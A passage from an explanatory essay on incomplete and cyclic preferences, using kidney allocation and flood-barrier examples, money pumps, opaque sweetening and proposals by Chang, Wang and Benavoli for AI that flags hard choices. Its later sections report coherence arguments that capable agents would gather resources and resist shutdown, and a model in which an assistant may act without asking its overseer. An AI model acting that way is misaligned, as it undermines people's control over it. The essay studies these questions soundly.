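| Forced choices between equal options form a cycle | Merge the cycle into a tie | Judgements about options outside the cycle | Every strict judgement within it | Existing answers, and confirmation that the options are equal |
| A few careless answers form a cycle | Fewest reversals, or best-fitting scores | Most judgements | The judgements it reverses or turns into ties | Existing answers, ideally with repeats |
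| A person's ranking changes between occasions | Probabilities over rankings | How often each option wins | Which ranking applies on a given day | Many repeated answers |
| A person firmly holds a cycle | Skew-symmetric utility, or points for differences | The whole cycle | The distinction between "equal" and "can't say" | Every pair, or a sample of pairs plus the options' features |
| Pooled comparisons of many responses form a cycle | General preference model, with a Nash equilibrium to choose | The margin for each pair | Who disagreed, and usually a definite choice | Large numbers of comparisons |
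| A person holds a broken chain | Choice function | Which options are acceptable from each pair | Why both options in a pair are acceptable | An answer for every pair that allows "either" |
| A new option makes an old one acceptable | Choice function, or redescribed options | The effect of the menu | Predictions for new menus, unless the builder knows what changed | Answers for many menus, or the person's reason |
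| The same ranking could rest on different reasons | Model of values or norms | The reasons, and how they apply to new cases | Any guarantee of a complete or consistent ranking | Interviews, explanations and negotiated standards |

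## Acting when options are unranked or form a cycle

A hospital with one kidney has to give it to someone, even if the doctor hasn't ranked the leading patients against each other. The standard rule is to choose any maximal option, meaning one that no other available option beats. The first doctor ranks Amara above Bruno and doesn't rank Celia against either, so the hospital may choose Amara or Celia but not Bruno.

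A partial order over a finite list always has a maximal option. A search can find one by starting anywhere and moving to a better option whenever there is one. Transitivity makes each new option better than all the earlier ones, so the search never revisits an option and must eventually stop. In the third doctor's cycle, the search goes from Amara to Bruno to Celia and back to Amara, and never stops. Each patient ranks below another, so the rule allows none of them. The builder then has to merge or repair the cycle, or use an equilibrium lottery.

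A broken chain still leaves a maximal option, but the result depends on the procedure. The second doctor ranks Amara above Bruno and Bruno above Celia, but won't compare Amara with Celia. If the hospital considers all three together, only Amara is maximal. If it first chooses Amara over Bruno and then compares her with Celia, both Amara and Celia are maximal. With a partial order, shortlisting in stages gives the same result as choosing from the full list. Benavoli and colleagues describe this condition as a usual minimum for rational choice.

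Maximality can also permit too many options. Suppose Bruno had waited four years instead of two. The first doctor thinks a year of waiting is worth between zero and two years of life. This range gives the following scores.

| Value of a year's wait, in years of life | Amara | Bruno | Celia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| 1 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 31 |

All three patients are now maximal, because the order of every pair changes somewhere in the range. But Bruno never comes first. Amara leads when a year's wait is worth less than seven-eighths of a year of life, and Celia leads when it is worth more. If one of these exchange rates is correct and the doctor doesn't know which, choosing Bruno is certainly a mistake.

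A stricter rule, which decision theorists call E-admissibility, allows only options that come first on at least one of the model's functions. It excludes Bruno, but its results depend on which functions the builder lists. A patient with 17 years to gain and a six-year wait would come first in the middle row, with 23 points, but not in the top or bottom row. Adding the middle row to a model with only the other two makes this patient eligible without changing any of the model's rankings.

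### Narrowing the choice at midnight

Suppose the kidney arrives at midnight, surgeons must start by noon, and each hour of delay shortens the recipient's expected life by about two weeks. The software reports that Amara and Celia are both maximal on the original figures.

The software could phone the doctor, but that takes time and attention. A call helps if the doctor has information the software lacks or the authority to decide what the hospital will prioritize. If the software's order already reflects everything the doctor thinks, an answer at one in the morning may be arbitrary. Some decisions also leave no time to ask. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents. People have to settle the policy for such systems in advance.

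More evidence helps only if some possible result would change the ranking, and the software can check this before anyone orders a test. Amara would rank above Celia at every exchange rate only if Celia's expected gain fell from 13 years to less than four. Celia would rank above Amara only if Amara's gain fell from 20 years to less than 13, or Celia's rose above 20. A four-hour test of whether Celia's immune system would reject the kidney could change the ranking, but running it would lose about eight weeks of life. A scan that could shift either estimate by at most two years could not change the ranking, so it is not worth waiting for.

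Waiting is worse still, because the kidney deteriorates while the eight-year difference between the patients' waits stays the same. Delay makes more sense when something relevant is about to change, for example if a second kidney is on its way.

A random draw is quick and gives both patients an equal chance. Wang notes that it may be fairer than other methods but partly releases the decision-maker from accountability, because their reasoning did not determine the result. Any fault in the list of maximal options also carries over to the draw. If Bruno had waited four years, he would have a one-in-three chance even though he would not come first at any exchange rate. If there were three patients like Celia instead of one, Amara's chance would fall from a half to a quarter.

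The last method is to follow a default rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longest. The doctor can apply the rule without deliberating, and the hospital can explain it to patients' families. But the rule favors the same kind of patient every time, so over the years it amounts to a ranking that the doctor never endorsed.

Applying a default to each unranked pair can even create a cycle. Suppose the default favours whoever lives closest to the hospital, and Bruno lives closest, followed by Celia and Amara. The default ranks Bruno above Celia and Celia above Amara, but the doctor ranks Amara above Bruno. The software should therefore find the maximal patients first, here Amara and Celia, and apply the default only to them, which selects Celia.

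The hospital could combine these methods by running the rejection test, calling its panel while the laboratory works, and using a published default if neither has settled the choice by four o'clock.

### Swapping down to a worse option

Choosing any maximal option at each step can lead to a bad result overall. The official in the earlier example couldn't rank the archive against any flood barrier that saves three to seven lives. Suppose the official has set money aside for a barrier that saves four.

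1. The official may switch the money to the archive, because neither project is better.
2. The official may then switch from the archive to a barrier that saves three lives, for the same reason.

After two acceptable swaps, the official has a worse barrier than the original and has lost a life for nothing. This can happen even if the official knows from the start which offers are coming. EJT traces this money pump to a 1997 suggestion by Ruth Chang. A hospital can fall into the same pattern if it turns Amara down at midnight, leans towards Celia, and then gives Amara the kidney at six in the morning.

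The argument is weaker than the money pump against cycles because the official has no preference either way and could refuse to swap, whereas someone with cyclic preferences prefers each swap. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, likewise note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

EJT proposes preventing the loss with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, the official keeps the archive and refuses the barrier that saves three lives, because they have already given up the barrier that saves four. EJT also argues that the policy never requires anyone to act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers and their own later choices.

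The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the policy forbids an option because it is worse than the rejected barrier, and the only alternative left is worse than that option. By transitivity, the alternative is also worse than the barrier. Everything the official could now get is therefore worse than the barrier, and an official who foresaw this would never have rejected it.

The policy can fail when the official lacks foresight. If a fire destroys the archive after the official has chosen it, and the only projects left are a barrier that saves two lives and one that saves three, the policy forbids both. It therefore needs an exception for surprises. EJT holds that a loss someone couldn't foresee isn't evidence that their preferences are defective.

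### Choices that depend on the past

The main objection to the policy is that it makes choices depend on the past. Suppose a second official has the same preferences but began with the archive and never had the option of a barrier that saves four lives. Both officials now hold the archive and can swap it for a barrier that saves three. Only the second official may accept, although both face the same two projects with the same effects. Gustafsson's argument against cycles assumed that past offers should not affect present choices.

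A defender can answer that the official uses the past only to decide between options they don't rank. The official never has to turn down an option they prefer, unlike an academic with cyclic preferences, who has to turn down a preferred contract to stick to a plan.

However, a single refusal can rule out several later choices. An official who chooses the archive instead of a barrier that saves seven lives can't later accept a barrier that saves three, four, five or six. The official then acts as if the archive were better than all four of those barriers. Someone who saw only these choices would record four rankings that the official never made.

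The policy matters in AI safety because of coherence arguments. People who make these arguments claim that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility, because any other agent can end up with less of what it values and nothing in return. They often add that agents that maximise expected utility would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.

EJT checked the theorems that these arguments cite and found that none supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about avoidable losses. The Complete Class Theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that capable agents will have them. That leaves money pumps, which can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences only if the agent doesn't follow a policy like EJT's.

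This reply refutes the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to avoidable losses. It doesn't show that capable agents will have incomplete preferences, because training might produce complete ones for other reasons, such as a developer rewarding the system with a single score. It also only partly answers Gustafsson's claim, which is about what rationality requires. Someone who thinks past offers should be irrelevant can still call the official irrational without predicting anything about machines.

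### Two boxes and a dollar

Incomplete preferences cause another problem when outcomes are uncertain. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, discusses preferences that pass the small-improvement test. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents the resulting puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, with two closed boxes and a fair coin. Suppose the coin has determined which box holds a ski holiday and which holds a beach holiday, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar.

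| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand box | Ski holiday | Beach holiday |
| Right-hand box | Beach holiday and $1 | Ski holiday and $1 |

Two plausible rules conflict on whether someone who can't rank the holidays has to prefer the right-hand box. Stochastic Dominance compares only the chances of each outcome. Both boxes give an even chance of either holiday, and the right-hand box adds a dollar, so it is better by this rule. Statewise Maximality compares what is in the boxes for each way the coin could have landed. On heads, the person doesn't prefer a beach holiday and a dollar to a ski holiday. On tails, they don't prefer a ski holiday and a dollar to a beach holiday. Either way, they don't prefer what is in the right-hand box, so this rule doesn't require them to prefer the box.

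The conflict arises only when preferences are incomplete. If the person valued the holidays exactly equally, the dollar would make the right-hand box better whether the coin landed heads or tails. If the person preferred skiing by more than a dollar, the left-hand box would be better on heads and the right-hand box on tails, so Statewise Maximality would not apply.

One argument for Statewise Maximality is that it is permissible to defer to what one would think with full information. Anyone who opened both boxes would have no preference between them, so it is permissible to have none before opening them. Francis and Gustafsson respond with a simpler case, in which one box contains an extra dollar if a coin landed heads and an otherwise identical box contains it if the coin landed tails. Someone who knew how the coin landed would prefer the box with the dollar, but someone who doesn't know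 should be indifferent. Deferring to a better-informed self therefore can't be right for every attitude, and it is hard to explain why it should be right for a lack of preference.

Another argument is that only final outcomes matter, so a state in which the person prefers neither outcome should not affect the choice. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this reasoning also supports a stronger rule, which is to prefer any gamble that is better in some states and worse in none. That rule produces a cycle when three states are equally likely.

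| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ski and $1 | Beach | Ski |
| Gamble 2 | Ski | Ski and $1 | Beach |
| Gamble 3 | Beach | Ski | Ski and $1 |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 in the first state, and the person has no preference between them in the other two states. Likewise, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the second state, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1 in the third. The rule therefore ranks the gambles in a cycle, although all three offer the same prizes with the same chances.

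The case for taking the dollar seems stronger. Taking it is also the better choice in a model with several utility functions, because the two boxes have the same average holiday value under every function and one has an extra dollar.

Such a model conflicts with a weaker rule called Negative Dominance, under which one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Taking the dollar satisfies this rule, since a ski holiday and a dollar is better than a ski holiday. In a case from Francis and Gustafsson, a job offer comes with a choice between a sure package of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with even chances of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the sure package is better on both counts. Yet someone might be unable to rank the sure package against either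 package in the gamble, and preferring the sure package would then violate Negative Dominance.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) derives a conflict between Negative Dominance and independence, the assumption about mixing lotteries. Models with several utility functions also assume independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) keeps Negative Dominance and treats the conflict as an argument against incomplete preferences. Francis and Gustafsson instead reject Negative Dominance, because it depends only on overall rankings and not on the considerations behind them. The job example supports their view, since someone who cares about pay and holidays has a good reason to take the sure package even if they can't rank it against either of the others.

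### Chang's proposal to flag hard choices

Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, proposes that software should be able to choose either option, recommend a coin flip, or report that the choice is hard. In Chang's example, a hiring program finds two leading candidates. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The program flags the choice as hard, and a hiring committee takes over.

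The committee can either commit to productivity as something the firm stands for or pick Arun without committing to anything, which Chang calls drifting. If it commits, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, without changing any ranking it has already produced. If it drifts, the program records the pick but continues to treat similar cases as hard.

A partial-order model can make the first kind of update by narrowing its range of exchange rates. Suppose the transplant panel commits to Celia because of her long wait. The software drops every rate at which a year of waiting is worth no more than seven-eighths of a year of life. Celia now ranks above Amara, and Amara still ranks above Bruno, so Celia also ranks above Bruno, even though the panel never discussed that pair.

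Chang holds that software can't replace the committee by predicting its commitment, even perfectly. On this view, a commitment gives an option value it didn't have before, so without a real commitment the software has nothing to record. The approach doesn't depend entirely on Chang's theory of parity, because the same mathematics could fit other explanations of hard choices. As of April 2025, Chang and colleagues were still building the model.

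The main objection is that involving people often defeats the purpose of automation. Wang argues this in response to a 2024 chapter in which Chang made a similar proposal, and adds that an arbitrary pick is fine for some hard choices. Chang accepts that the design would make AI too slow for some uses, but thinks AI is poorly suited to fields full of hard choices anyway. This reply is more convincing for foster care than for driving, where a human driver has no time to deliberate either.

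Commitments also make results depend on the order in which cases arrive. Chang welcomes this as a sign that human values develop. But a patient could be denied a kidney because of a commitment the panel made a week earlier, even though an identical patient would have had an even chance before that commitment.

### What an optimising agent can recognise

Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify hard choices because their designers build them to optimise. Self-driving cars, for example, commonly score each possible path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. An agent that relies on a single score can't identify any choice as hard. The other common method applies the unanimity rule to the objectives. That rule can't rank even preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake, so a pair it leaves unranked isn't necessarily a hard choice.

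As a remedy, Wang suggests using a group of scoring models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree. A partial-order model with several utility functions already works this way.

Disagreement among the models is hard to interpret. Models trained on limited data will disagree because of estimation error, even if the person has a firm preference. Wang distinguishes incomparability from uncertainty, but a group of models produces the same output in both cases. To treat disagreement as incomparability, the builder has to know that the person would accept each set of weights, which requires the kind of questioning that the group of models was meant to replace.

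Wang argues that even an agent that could identify hard choices would be unable to resolve them. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means forming a preference by deliberating and changing one's own aims, as a person might when deciding what kind of life to lead. Existing systems that adjust their own objectives do so within limits that people have set. Wang doesn't conclude that developers should remove those limits, because an agent that revises its aims might adopt harmful ones and would be harder to interpret.

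It is also unclear why an agent acting for someone else would need this ability. The transplant software needs the panel's decision between Amara and Celia, or a policy the panel has approved, rather than a preference of its own.

### Whether incomplete preferences keep people in control

Benavoli and colleagues argued in December 2025 that a safe AI assistant must allow for incomplete human preferences. In their model, the assistant can carry out a new plan, keep the current one, or ask a person who can block the new plan.

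Suppose the new plan is equally likely to be four points better or two points worse than the current one. If the assistant carries it out without asking, the average gain is one point. If it first asks a fully rational person, the average gain is two, because that person accepts the plan only when it is better. Asking is therefore the best choice unless the asking itself loses more than one point. If the assistant already knew the plan's value, asking would gain nothing, and even a tiny loss from asking would lead it to act alone.

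Forcing people to choose between options they can't rank makes a rational person look error-prone, which gives the assistant less reason to ask them. Letting people say that neither option is better removes this problem. Benavoli and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives. They also expect an assistant to ask more often when it has to learn several utility functions instead of one. They handle shutdown commands differently, by giving them absolute priority over every other task.

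Asking the person is never worse than acting alone, but it isn't always better. Suppose a doctor's current plan gives the kidney to Celia, the assistant is considering Amara, and the doctor doesn't rank the two outcomes. In the model, a person keeps the current plan unless the new one is better, so asking leaves the kidney with Celia, while acting alone gives it to Amara. Both actions are maximal, so an assistant that may choose any maximal action may act without asking. To keep the person in control, the designer has to add a rule that the assistant asks whenever asking is maximal.
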